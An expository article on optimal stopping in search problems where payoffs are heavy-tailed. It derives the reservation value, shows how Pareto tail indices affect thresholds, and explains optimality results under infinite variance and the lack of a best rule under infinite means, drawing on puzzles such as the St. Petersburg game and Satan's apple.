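# Optimal stopping when the possible payoff of continued search is unbounded

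## The search problem, the reservation value and heavy tails

Optimal stopping is the part of probability theory that deals with when to act as observations arrive one at a time. Search is one of its standard problems. A house owner receives one offer a day and pays living costs while waiting. An unemployed worker looks at one job after another, losing time and wages with each look. Both can take the current offer or keep searching, and the usual solution is to accept the first offer that reaches a certain threshold. The threshold is set by weighing the cost of one more look against its average gain. This rule works well when offers stay within a moderate range. It needs more care when a tiny share of offers is enormously larger than the rest, because the average then depends on offers the searcher will almost never see, and in extreme cases it is infinite.

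### The model

Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* models search as a sequence of independent draws X₁, X₂, X₃, … from the same distribution, which the searcher knows. Each draw costs a fixed amount c > 0, and the searcher may stop after any draw.

The net payoff from stopping is the value of the find taken minus the cost of all draws made. It depends on recall, the right to go back and take an earlier find. Without recall, an offer lapses as soon as the searcher turns it down, so the net payoff after n draws is Xₙ − nc. With recall, it is Mₙ − nc, where Mₙ is the largest of the n draws. Searching forever counts as a payoff of minus infinity, since the total cost grows without limit.

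A stopping rule specifies whether to stop or continue based only on the draws seen so far. Without recall, "take the largest of the first hundred offers" is not a stopping rule, because a searcher looking at offer 40 cannot know whether offer 70 will beat it.

The net payoff of any rule is random, so comparing rules requires summarizing each rule's possible payoffs in a single number. The standard theory uses the expectation, or mean, written E, which is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. If the expectation is finite, the average of many independent repetitions approaches it. The variance, which measures spread, is the expectation of the squared distance from the mean, and it is finite only if the expectation of X² (the second moment) is finite.

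According to Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, four papers introduced and solved this problem almost simultaneously. MacQueen and Miller (1960), in *Optimal Persistence Policies*, asked whether to start a search and, if so, whether to continue it. Derman and Sacks (1960), in *Replacement of periodically inspected equipment*, approached it as a maintenance problem, in which an inspector periodically checks a machine's deterioration and decides when to replace it. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, proved a general theorem and used search with recall as the worked example. Sakaguchi (1961) treated the version without recall. Economists call it the job search problem and credit it to George Stigler, who wrote on it in 1961 and 1962.

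### Deriving the reservation value

In the version without recall, V* denotes the best expected net payoff that any rule can achieve. The searcher pays c and sees an offer x. The searcher cannot recover c either way, and rejecting the offer means losing x. After a rejection, the searcher faces the original problem again, with the same distribution and cost, so continuing is worth V*. The searcher should therefore accept x if it is at least V* and otherwise continue. This makes V* the reservation value, the offer at which stopping and continuing are equally good.

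One draw is thus worth the larger of X and V*, less its cost:

V* = E max(X, V*) − c

Subtract V* from both sides. The difference between max(X, V*) and V* is X − V* when the draw beats V* and zero when it does not, a quantity written (X − V*)+. This leaves the equation on which most of search theory rests:

E(X − V*)+ = c

The left side is the average improvement that one more draw brings to somebody who already holds V*. As Ferguson points out in the chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, it falls continuously from infinity to zero as V* rises, so for every positive c there is exactly one solution. (This assumes that the positive part of X has a finite mean.)

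With recall, the searcher keeps the best find so far, m. Chow and Robbins begin with the expected net gain from one more draw, E(X − m)+ − c, which is positive when m is below V* and negative when m is above it. Looking only one step ahead is safe here because m never falls, so once another draw is not worth its cost, no later draw will be. Chow and Robbins call this the monotone case. In other stopping problems, looking only one step ahead is often a mistake, since a draw that is not worth its cost by itself may lead to later ones that are.

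The searcher with recall therefore also stops at the first draw that reaches V*. Every earlier draw fell short of V*, so the searcher never returns to one, and the right of recall has no value in this model. This result depends on the cost per draw being constant. Chow and Robbins also allow costs that rise from draw to draw, which lowers the threshold as the search goes on. An offer that was too low at the third draw may then be good enough at the tenth, and a searcher with recall can return to it.

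V* is both the threshold and the expected net payoff. To see why, let p be the chance that a draw reaches V*. The search lasts 1/p draws on average, so its expected cost is c/p. The accepted draw exceeds V* by an average of E(X − V*)+ divided by p, which is also c/p because E(X − V*)+ = c. The accepted draw is therefore worth V* + c/p on average, and subtracting the expected cost of the search leaves V*. Chow and Robbins call this "an elegant relation".

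There is also a short proof that no other rule beats V*. Ferguson and Klass reproduce the inequality behind it, which Robbins credited to David Burdick. Whatever the draws turn out to be,

Xₙ − nc ≤ V* + the sum, over all n draws, of [(Xᵢ − V*)+ − c]

because the sum contains the last draw's excess over V*, all n costs, and some further terms that cannot be negative. By the definition of V*, each square bracket has mean zero. If a stopping rule uses a finite number of draws on average, a standard result (Wald's equation) gives the whole sum mean zero as well, and the expected net payoff is at most V*. The same inequality holds with Mₙ in place of Xₙ, so the proof covers recall too. The variance of X appears nowhere in it, and the threshold rule does in fact stay optimal when the variance is infinite, though only in a sense that takes some care to state.

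Ferguson's example makes the numbers concrete. Suppose that offers are uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. For a threshold v in the range, E(X − v)+ comes to (1 − v)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

V* = 1 − √(2c), for c up to 1/2.

With c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One draw in five reaches it, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.10. Accepted offers are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 and average 0.9, so the expected payoff after search costs is 0.8. If c falls to 0.005, the average search doubles to ten draws, but the threshold rises only to 0.9 because no offer can exceed 1.

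For c above 1/2, the solution is V* = 1/2 − c, which is negative. A searcher who has to make one draw accepts whatever it yields, and one who doesn't have to search should stay out. This answers MacQueen and Miller's question about whether to start a search. When staying out pays zero, a search is worth starting only if V* is positive.

### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

Unlike the uniform distribution, many sources of payoffs have no known maximum. V* then depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly the probability of a payoff above x falls as x grows.

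The simplest model of a slowly shrinking tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is x to the power −α, for x of at least 1. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α makes very large values more common. With α = 2, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. With α = 1, the proportions are one in ten and one in a hundred. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls no faster than a power of x as x grows. In thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal (the bell curve) and the exponential, this probability falls faster than any power.

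For a Pareto distribution, the expectation of X to the power m is finite only when m is less than α.

- The mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less.
- The variance is finite when α is above 2, and infinite when α is 2 or less.

Between 1 and 2 there is a perfectly good average with an infinite spread around it.

Real data fall on both sides of these thresholds. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, estimated exponents for the densities of a dozen quantities. Subtracting 1 from each gives a tail index of about 2.5 for sales of American bestsellers, 2.0 for citations to scientific papers, 1.3 for city populations, 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans and 0.8 for the intensity of wars. The index for wars implies an infinite mean. The index for citations is almost exactly at the boundary between finite and infinite variance, and the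 quoted errors are too narrow to settle which side it is on, because they cover sampling error but not the chance that a power law is the wrong model. Newman regards some of the twelve power laws as unconfirmed, including the one for book sales, which span little more than a factor of ten.

The tail of the payoff distribution determines how quickly the best of N draws tends to grow with N. In *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) define the typical value of this maximum as the level that about one draw in N exceeds. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, this level is the natural logarithm of N, so the best find is typically about 7 in a thousand draws and 14 in a million. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the corresponding values are roughly 3.1 and 4.8, an increase of about half. For a Pareto distribution,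 the level is N to the power 1/α, so with α = 1.5 it rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000.

Heavy-tailed maxima are also less predictable. As N grows, the best of N normal draws clusters more tightly around its typical value, whereas the best of N Pareto draws has a power-law tail with the same index α as a single draw. Two equally long searches of the same heavy-tailed source can therefore end with very different results. Within a single search, the largest draw also tends to be well above the second largest. *Theory of Financial Risk* gives the ratio between them as around 2 to the power 1/α, which is close to 1 for thin tails, 2 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 0.5.

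### What the tail does to the threshold

For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the equation for the reservation value has an explicit solution:

V* = (1 / ((α − 1)c)) to the power 1/(α − 1)

It holds if c is at most 1/(α − 1), which keeps V* at 1 or above. The table compares six sources at c = 0.01.

| Distribution of draws | V* | Average number of draws | Average cost of search | Average find accepted |
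| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 1.94 | 38 | 0.38 | 2.32 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 100 | 1.00 | 5.61 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 7.07 | 354 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 40,000 | 8 million | 80,000 | 120,000 |

The thresholds of these distributions differ far more than their means. A single draw averages 1.5 for the Pareto distribution with α = 3 and 3 for the one with α = 1.5, yet the threshold is more than five thousand times higher for α = 1.5. This is because of the average amount by which a draw exceeds v, given that it does exceed v. For the normal distribution this average excess shrinks as v rises, and for the exponential it stays the same. For the Pareto it is v/(α − 1), which grows in proportion to v. Under a Pareto distribution, a searcher who already holds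 a large find is therefore unlikely to beat it on the next draw, but can expect to beat it by a lot if they do.

In the bottom row, a searcher who has made a thousand draws has paid 10 and typically holds something worth about 100. The rule is still to continue, and the expected number of remaining draws is eight million, the same as at the start. A lower cost per draw makes this more extreme. Cutting c from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the normal searcher's threshold from 1.94 to 3.36, and the threshold in the bottom row from 40,000 to 400 million.

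### Unbounded payoffs and infinite means

Payoffs with no upper limit do not by themselves cause these problems. The normal distribution has no upper limit, yet V* exists for every cost, and the search in the table ends after 38 draws on average. Ferguson proves a stronger result in *Applications. Markov Models*, using a prophet who can see every future draw and picks the best moment to stop. If the positive part of X has a finite second moment, the prophet's expected net payoff is at most that second moment divided by 2c. No stopping rule can do better than the prophet, so the same finite bound applies to every rule. For the normal distribution in the table, the bound is 25.

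For a mean to be infinite, large values must grow in size at least as fast as they become rare. The Pareto distribution with α = 1 is the borderline case. Draws between 1 and 2 contribute about 0.69 to the mean, as do draws between 2 and 4 and every later doubling, so the total is infinite. With a normal distribution, the contributions of successive doublings quickly fall towards zero, and the mean is finite even though the possible values are unbounded.

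Newman explains that any sample from a source with an infinite mean still has a finite average, because it consists of finitely many finite numbers. But the averages differ wildly from one sample to the next, and occasionally one is huge, so the average of one sample does not predict the next. When α is 1 or less, the expected gain from one more draw is infinite whatever the searcher already holds, so no value of V* solves the equation.

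## Finite mean, infinite variance: in what sense the threshold rule is still optimal

For a Pareto source with α between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, the variance is infinite, and the threshold rule still earns V* on average. The usual proof that no other rule does better requires a finite variance. Without it, whether the threshold rule is optimal depends on how one ranks a rule whose expected net payoff is undefined.

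### Two conditions for an optimal rule

Some stopping problems have no best rule. For example, if stopping after n draws paid 1 − 1/n and never stopping paid nothing, stopping one draw later would always pay more. The general theory excludes such cases with two conditions. Let Yₙ be the net payoff from stopping after n draws, and Y∞ the payoff from never stopping.

- The largest net payoff anywhere in the sequence, sup Yₙ, has a finite expectation.
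- In the long run, Yₙ does not keep returning to levels above Y∞ (formally, lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞).

The example fails the second condition. When both conditions hold, an optimal rule exists, which is to stop as soon as the payoff in hand is at least as large as the best expected payoff from continuing. Vinci and Lidar (2016), in *Optimally Stopped Optimization*, apply this theory to deciding when to stop rerunning a randomized algorithm. They explain that the first condition means that even a prophet who foresees every draw has a finite expected reward.

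In the search problem, a finite mean is enough to satisfy the second condition, because it ensures that only finitely many draws exceed half the total cost paid up to that draw. The net payoff therefore tends to minus infinity as the search continues, which is also the payoff for never stopping.

The first condition is stricter. For the prophet to net more than z, some draw n must exceed z + nc. Summing the probabilities of these events over all n gives roughly E(X − z)+ divided by c, which for a Pareto source is proportional to z to the power −(α − 1). The prophet's payoff thus has a tail index of α − 1, one lower than that of a single draw, because the prophet can look through about z/c draws before the costs become comparable to z. Its mean is finite only if α − 1 is above 1, so α must be above 2, which is also the condition for X to have finite variance. Chow and Robbins prove more generally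 that the prophet's expected payoff is finite exactly when the positive part of X has a finite second moment.

Later work on more general problems has kept a condition of this kind. For example, *Undiscounted optimal stopping with unbounded rewards* (Palczewski and Stettner, 2018) allows rewards without an upper limit but assumes that the largest reward ever on offer has a finite mean.

### What a finite mean is enough to prove

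An ordinary searcher cannot attain the prophet's infinite expectation. If draws are never negative, the find a searcher accepts is at most the sum of all the draws made. By Wald's equation, the expected value of the accepted find is therefore at most k times the mean of X for a searcher who makes k draws on average and has no foresight.

Chow and Robbins proved two results. If X has a finite mean, the threshold rule is the best of all rules with a finite expected number of draws. If the positive part of X also has a finite second moment, it is the best of all rules. The second-moment condition is needed only for rules whose expected number of draws is infinite. For these rules, their argument amounts to splitting the cost of each draw in half. A searcher who paid only the first half would have a finite expected gain, because even the prophet would. The second half has an infinite expected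 total, so the full net payoff has expectation minus infinity. When the variance is infinite, the first step fails. The expected gain and the expected cost may then both be infinite, which leaves their difference undefined.

Herbert Robbins returned to the problem in a 1970 paper, *Optimal Stopping*. Ferguson and Klass report that he assumed only a finite mean and showed that the threshold rule is the best of all rules with a finite expected loss. The loss is the size of the net payoff when it is negative and zero otherwise, and the gain is the net payoff when it is positive and zero otherwise. The expected net payoff is the expected gain minus the expected loss, so it is undefined only if both are infinite.

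Robbins's restriction makes a difference only for rules whose expected loss and expected gain are both infinite. A rule with an infinite expected loss and a finite expected gain has expectation minus infinity, so it is already worse than V*. Few people would want a search with an infinite expected loss, but Ferguson and Klass find it much less obvious that a searcher should refuse one whose expected gain is also infinite.

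### Rules with an infinite expected gain

Ferguson and Klass show that such a rule exists for every infinite-variance distribution, so the restriction is always necessary. Their first example is the rule of stopping at the first draw worth at least twice the search costs so far. A searcher who stops at draw n under this rule nets at least nc, and if the second moment is infinite, these gains have an infinite expectation.

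The proof needs draws that can fall below 2c. A Pareto draw is always at least 1, so when c is small the searcher has to start applying the test later. However, the searcher may never stop. With α = 1.5 and c = 0.02, a searcher who starts applying the test at the millionth draw has an infinite expected gain and a 78% chance of searching forever. Ferguson and Klass concede that this would not have impressed Robbins, whose rules had to stop with probability one.

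Their second theorem meets that requirement. Whenever the mean is finite and the second moment infinite, there is a rule that stops with probability one and has infinite expected gain, whatever the cost per draw. The rule stops at the first n for which Xₙ exceeds a rising threshold aₙ. They choose the numbers aₙ so that the chance of still searching shrinks to zero, but slowly enough for the expected gain to diverge.

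For a Pareto source with α = 1.5, their construction gives a threshold of roughly (2n)^(2/3), and the chance of still searching after n draws is about 1/(4√n). This threshold grows more slowly than the total cost of searching. With c = 0.02, both are 10,000 at the 500,000th draw. By the four-millionth draw, the searcher has paid 80,000 and will accept 40,000. Very few searches last that long, but enough do to make the expected loss infinite, as the expected gain is. When only searches that end within n draws are counted, the expected gain grows like log n and the expected loss grows like √n.

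### Comparing rules by their long-run average

Ferguson and Klass use this difference in speed to rank the rules. They borrow the idea of extended expectation, which Robbins and Samuel defined in a 1966 paper. The extended expectation of a random payoff is the value that the average of independent repetitions converges to with probability one. It equals the ordinary expectation whenever that exists, including when it is plus or minus infinity. When the ordinary expectation is undefined, the average may still tend to plus or minus infinity, and that is then the extended expectation.

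The main theorem assumes only a finite mean and covers every stopping rule, without excluding any beforehand. Under any rule, the net payoff has either a finite expectation of at most V* or an extended expectation of minus infinity, so no rule does better than V*.

The proof starts from Burdick's inequality, which bounds the net payoff by V* plus a sum of terms (Xᵢ − V*)+ − c, one for each draw. These terms have mean zero, so when the expected number of draws is infinite, multiplying the two to find the expected sum gives zero times infinity, which is undefined. Ferguson and Klass therefore replace V* with a slightly larger number v. The inequality still holds, and each term, now (Xᵢ − v)+ − c, has a mean slightly below zero.

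Next, imagine somebody who repeats the search over and over, beginning each new search where the last one ended in a single long sequence of draws. The average total of these terms per search is the product of two quantities:

(average term per draw) × (average number of draws per search)

By the law of large numbers, the first factor converges to its mean, which is negative, and the second converges to the expected number of draws, which may be infinite. Their product is therefore negative in the long run, and it goes to minus infinity if the expected number of draws is infinite. In both cases the average net payoff ends up below v. Since v can be arbitrarily close to V*, no rule can average more than V* in the long run. The idea of repeating the search comes from David Blackwell's 1946 proof of Wald's equation.

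The argument also shows that a rule's average is at most V* if its expected number of draws is finite, and tends to minus infinity if that number is infinite. The rising threshold above has an infinite expected number of draws, because chances of 1/(4√n) add up to infinity.

Ferguson and Klass then construct a rule that seems to contradict their own theorem. The construction requires a finite mean but an infinite E(X log X), as with a tail that falls like 1/(x log² x). The searcher again uses a rising threshold and stops with probability one. For each n, the probability of reaching draw n is multiplied by the expected net payoff from stopping there, after subtracting the full nc. These products are positive from some n onward, and their sum is plus infinity, which looks better than any V*. Yet the average net payoff over repeated searches tends to minus infinity.

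The two results are compatible because the stage-by-stage sum is not the expected net payoff, which doesn't exist here. The sum offsets the many poor finds accepted at draw n with the rare enormous ones accepted at the same draw, before moving on to draw n + 1. Because the gains and losses are both infinite, the total depends on the order of addition. In actual searches, very long, losing searches turn up before the finds that would have offset the losses from shorter ones, so the results don't arrive in the order the sum uses.

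This construction requires E(X log X) to be infinite, but it is finite for any Pareto source with α above 1. With α = 1.5 and c = 0.02, even the stage-by-stage accounts for the rising threshold turn negative after about 13.5 million draws.

### The threshold rule in numbers

So the threshold rule is still optimal when the variance is infinite. The table shows what following it is like for three Pareto sources at c = 0.02.

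| | α = 3 | α = 2 | α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V*, also the expected net payoff | 5 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Expected number of draws | 125 | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of search | 2.5 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Average find accepted | 7.5 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Chance of a net loss | 7.5% | 22% | 40% |
| Median net payoff | 4.7 | 41 | 4,600 |

The expected cost of search has a simple form. A draw reaches V* with probability V* to the power −α, so the expected cost is c times V* to the power α. By the equation for V*, c(α − 1) is V* to the power −(α − 1), and substituting this gives

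expected cost of search = V*/(α − 1).

At α = 3, the searcher expects to spend half as much as the search nets. At α = 2, the two amounts are equal, and at α = 1.5, the searcher expects to spend 20,000 to net 10,000.

These averages conceal a wide spread. When V* is rarely reached, the length of the search is close to exponentially distributed, so its cost is about V*/(α − 1) times T, where T is exponential with mean 1. The accepted find is V* times Y, where Y is a fresh Pareto draw with the same α. The search ends in a net loss when Y is less than T/(α − 1), and the probability of this is

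α ∫ y^(−α−1) e^(−(α−1)y) dy, with y running from 1 to infinity.

Lowering the cost c raises V* and lengthens the search, but leaves the chance of a net loss almost unchanged. That chance approaches 100% as α falls towards 1. At α = 1.1 it is already 74%, and V* is near 10²⁷, although the mean of a single draw is only 11.

None of these losses shows that the searcher made a mistake, because money already spent doesn't change the prospects of further search.

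### Does excluding the other rules beg the question?

One can object that the threshold rule is optimal in Robbins's theorem only because of how the theorem restricts the competing rules. The theorem allows terrible rules, such as making a billion draws and keeping the last one, because their expectations are finite, but excludes rules that offer a real chance of enormous gains merely because their expectations are undefined. In *Applications. Markov Models*, Ferguson illustrates the difficulty by asking whether the reader would prefer a certain loss of $100, or a certain gain of $100, to a gamble with a Cauchy distribution, a symmetric distribution whose expected gain and expected loss are both infinite. He leaves the question unanswered and returns to assuming that the prophet's expected payoff is finite.

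The extended expectation doesn't settle Ferguson's question either. The average of any number of Cauchy payoffs has the same distribution as a single payoff, so it never converges and gives no basis for comparison with $100. The extended expectation does settle the search problem, because whenever a rule's expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, the losses outweigh the gains in the long run. The excluded rules can therefore be compared with the others, and they do worse. This is a good answer to the charge of begging the question, though it assumes that long-run averages are the right standard.

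That assumption is reasonable for somebody who really does search repeatedly, though the average can take a very long time to converge. Making it ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many searches when the variance is finite, but about a thousand times as many for the threshold rule at α = 1.5, where each search lasts a million draws on average.

Repeating the search can also change what the searcher gives up with each draw. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, study a searcher who begins a new search after every accepted find. There is no fee, but each draw takes one unit of time and each accepted find takes one more to carry out. The searcher maximizes the expected find divided by the expected length of a cycle. The best threshold r then solves E(X − r)+ = r, and r is also the average payoff per unit of time. This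 requires only that the positive part of X have a finite mean. For a Pareto source with α = 1.5, r is about 1.59, and the searcher accepts half of all draws on average. This threshold is far below 10,000 entirely because each draw uses time in which the searcher could be earning r, whereas a fee of 0.02 stays the same however rich the source is.

The appeal to repeated play is weaker for someone who searches only once, but another argument doesn't depend on repetition. Every real search has some maximum length. If a searcher follows any rule but stops at draw K at the latest, the expected number of draws is finite, so the expected net payoff is defined and is at most V*, for any finite K. Under the rules with undefined expectations, the infinite gains come from draws beyond every such limit, which no actual searcher will make. This argument still ranks rules by expected net payoff, though,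 and a single searcher may care more about the 40% chance of a loss.

A limit on the number of draws also reduces what the threshold rule can deliver. With recall, V* remains the right threshold under any limit, because another draw is worth its cost whenever the best find so far is below V*. But with α = 1.5, c = 0.02 and at most 100,000 draws, the searcher has only about a 10% chance of finding anything worth V* = 10,000 or more. Otherwise the search runs to the limit, at a cost of 2,000, and the best find is typically worth about 2,500.

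## Infinite mean: why no stopping rule is best

When α falls from 1.1 to 1, the draws change little. The level that one draw in a hundred exceeds rises from 66 to 100. But the mean becomes infinite, and there is no longer a reservation value.

### Every threshold has the same expected value

For any number v, a draw X is at most v + (X − v)+, so the mean of X is at most v + E(X − v)+. If the mean is infinite, then E(X − v)+ is infinite for every v. The equation for the reservation value, E(X − V*)+ = c, therefore has no solution, because the cost c is finite.

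A searcher can still pick a threshold and follow it, but for a Pareto source with α of 1 or less, every threshold v has an infinite expected net payoff. Reaching v takes v to the power α draws on average, so the expected cost is finite, but the accepted find is v times a fresh Pareto draw, so its mean is infinite. This holds even for v = 1, which means taking the first offer. Paying for a thousand draws, ignoring them and accepting the next one also has an infinite expected payoff, although it only adds a thousand wasted fees to the first-offer rule. The extended expectation doesn't distinguish between these rules either, because each one's long-run average tends to infinity.

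The oldest prospect of this kind is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it first lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. Yet three players in four win $4 or less. The chance of winning at least x is 2/x when x is a power of 2, so the prizes have a tail index of 1. Someone who pays c for each play and may keep only one prize faces the search problem with an infinite mean.

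The same entry discusses a variant by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, the Petrograd game, which pays a dollar more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expectations, so Colyvan compares them by averaging the difference between their prizes, outcome by outcome, which comes to one dollar. This method fails for the two stopping rules above because they accept different draws. The difference between the first draw and the thousand-and-first has an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, so its average is undefined.

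One payoff distribution stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level, and a higher chance of exceeding some. Ferguson and Klass treat dominance as sufficient reason to prefer a payoff, even one without a mean. By this standard, taking the first offer is better than wasting a thousand fees before taking it.

### An argument for never stopping

Four steps lead from expected value to a search that never ends.

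1. The searcher should rank options by expected value.
2. Any find in hand has a finite value, while continuing has an infinite expected value.
3. So the searcher should continue at every stage.
4. A searcher who continues at every stage pays without limit and never takes anything.

The problem may come from ranking options by expected value. James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, objects that this ranking makes a gamble with infinite expectation better than every one of its own prizes, which is absurd if the gambler only wants the prizes. A searcher who ranks this way knows before looking that they will trade any find for another draw. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defend assigning infinite value to a coin-flipping game with infinite expectation. If the number of flips is capped, the game has a finite value that keeps rising with the cap, and the full game is worth more than any capped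 version. That is a good reason not to give the full game a finite value, but it doesn't help a searcher choose among rules that all lack one.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because the value of continuing depends on what the searcher does later. Continuing is worth an infinite amount on average if they take the next offer, and minus infinity if they never take any offer. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, find the same mistake in a puzzle about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, but the next evening, before he can collect, God offers him another two days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts every such offer and so spends eternity in Hell. Each deal is good only if he eventually turns one down, and he never considers whether he will.

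Even if continuing is better at each stage, it doesn't follow that continuing at every stage is good. Arntzenius and colleagues explain that such inferences are safe with finitely many options, because one of them must be the best. With infinitely many, each option can be worse than the next, in which case none is best.

The last step assumes that the searcher can use a find only after stopping. When the mean is finite, the net payoff from stopping falls without limit as the search goes on. With recall and α below 1, it grows without limit, because the best of n draws grows roughly like n to the power 1/α, faster than the total cost. Never stopping is a disaster only because the searcher never collects the payoff, so someone who can hold one job while looking for the next loses nothing by looking forever.

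### Reaching any target with certainty

The difficulty remains even if we drop expected value as the criterion, because a searcher with unlimited funds and time can be certain of reaching any net payoff T.

Draw n nets more than T if it exceeds T + nc. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of independent events sum to infinity, then with probability one infinitely many of the events occur. So it is enough to show that the probabilities P(X > T + nc) sum to infinity. The appendix to *Applications. Markov Models* states that, for any random quantity Z, the expectation of its positive part is at most the sum of P(Z > n) over n = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Let Z be (X − T)/c. Then Z exceeds n exactly when X exceeds T + nc, and the expectation of its positive part is E(X − T)+ divided by c, which is infinite, so the sum is infinite too.

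With a finite mean, the sum is finite and reaching a given target is no longer certain. At α = 1.5 and c = 0.02, a searcher who insists on netting 10,000 has a 63% chance of ever doing so, and one who insists on a million has a 9.5% chance. At α = 1, both are certain to succeed, and half of all searches for a net 10,000 end within about 7,000 draws, at a cost of 140 or less.

It follows that for every stopping rule there is a better one. Given any rule, a searcher can draw a number Z at random from the distribution of its net payoff before starting, then search until the net payoff reaches Z + 1. (If the old rule may never stop, Z may be minus infinity, and any finite target will then do.) The new rule's payoff is always at least Z + 1, and Z has the same distribution as the old rule's payoff, so the new rule stochastically dominates the old one. Its median is also higher, so comparing rules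 by their medians instead of their means would not produce a best rule.

A rule that is certain to stop can be improved even more simply. The searcher follows it until it would stop, at net payoff y, and then continues until the net payoff reaches y + 1. The new rule gives a higher payoff on almost every sequence of draws, not just in distribution. This also brings back the argument for never stopping, now without expected values, since a searcher who has y can be certain of reaching y + 1, then y + 2, and so on.

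### What the certainty depends on

The searcher must be able to pay for draws on credit. The strategy resembles the casino system of doubling the stake after every loss, which is certain to win one unit if the gambler has unlimited credit. Suppose α = 1 and c = 2, so that each draw costs as much as the median draw is worth. For a large target T, half of all searches cost more than 3T before they succeed, and one in twenty costs more than 399T.

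Time and the supply of draws must be unlimited as well. At α = 1 and c = 0.02, netting a billion typically costs only 14 million, but it takes about 700 million draws, or 1,300 years at one draw a minute.

Finally, the cost per draw cannot grow too fast. If the total cost of n draws grows like n to the power b, with b at least 1, the chance that draw n reaches the target falls like n to the power −αb. These chances add up to infinity only if αb is at most 1. At α = 1, b therefore cannot exceed 1, but at α = 0.5 it can be as high as 2.

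In most real searches, credit probably runs out first. When each draw requires drilling a well or testing a drug, few lenders will keep financing a searcher who has found nothing. When draws are cheap, as in many computer searches, the searcher is more likely to run out of time or independent draws.

A limit on the number of draws removes the certainty but not the infinite expectation. Consider a searcher without recall who can make at most 1,000 draws and compares the expected values of stopping and continuing after each one. At α = 1 and c = 0.02, they turn down the first 999 offers because the next offer always has an infinite mean. The best of those 999 is typically around 1,000. They then have to accept the last offer, which is worth less than 2 half the time, after a search that cost 20.

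### Ever-better wine and Satan's apple

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. The owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, must decide when to drink it. Any date is worse than some later date, and never drinking it wastes the wine. This is the search problem without chance or fees. The owner has no best time to stop waiting, even though no expected payoff is infinite.

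Arntzenius and colleagues' main example, Satan's apple, is a little different. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because it gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

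Eve's puzzle resembles the search in that a series of improvements leads to disaster. But taking a piece is better for Eve whatever she does with the other pieces, while drawing again is better for the searcher only if they eventually stop. The man in Purgatory is a closer match, because he too takes a loss first and gets his reward only once he stops.

| Puzzle | Is there always a better option? | Does chance matter? | What happens if one always goes on? |
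| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search with an infinite mean | Yes | Yes | Endless costs and no find taken |
| St. Petersburg game, played once | No, playing beats any finite sum | Yes | The question does not arise |
| Ever-better wine | Yes | No | Nobody drinks the wine |
| Deals in Purgatory | Yes | No | Eternity in Hell |
| Satan's apple | Yes | No | All of the apple, and expulsion |

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the common feature of such puzzles "discontinuity at infinity". The options in a series keep improving, but the option they converge to is much worse than the trend suggests. A single St. Petersburg game lacks this feature because it has no series of choices. The search has an infinite expectation, like the St. Petersburg game, and no best time to stop, like the wine.

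### Binding and resolute choice

Arntzenius and colleagues recommend that Eve bind herself, if she can, for example by committing irrevocably to take the first million pieces and no others. There is no best number to commit to, but any finite number keeps her in the Garden. Similarly, a searcher could irrevocably instruct an agent to stop at a net payoff of a million.

Without such a commitment, a searcher who plans to stop at a million may not stop there. On reaching it, the searcher faces the same distribution and the same cost as before, and can be certain of a million and one by going on. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take each piece, and so to be expelled. They see this as a misfortune that can befall a rational person, not as a fault in her reasoning.

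There isn't even a consistent forecast of what a searcher without a commitment will do. Suppose that at every later stage they will choose whatever has the higher expected value. They could always take the next offer, whose mean is infinite, so continuing now is worth an infinite amount. But this is equally true at every later stage, so they will never stop, and continuing is worth minus infinity. If they stop now for that reason, they would also stop at the next draw, which makes one more draw worth taking again.

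One defence of standard decision theory holds that it does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and concludes that we should reject it.

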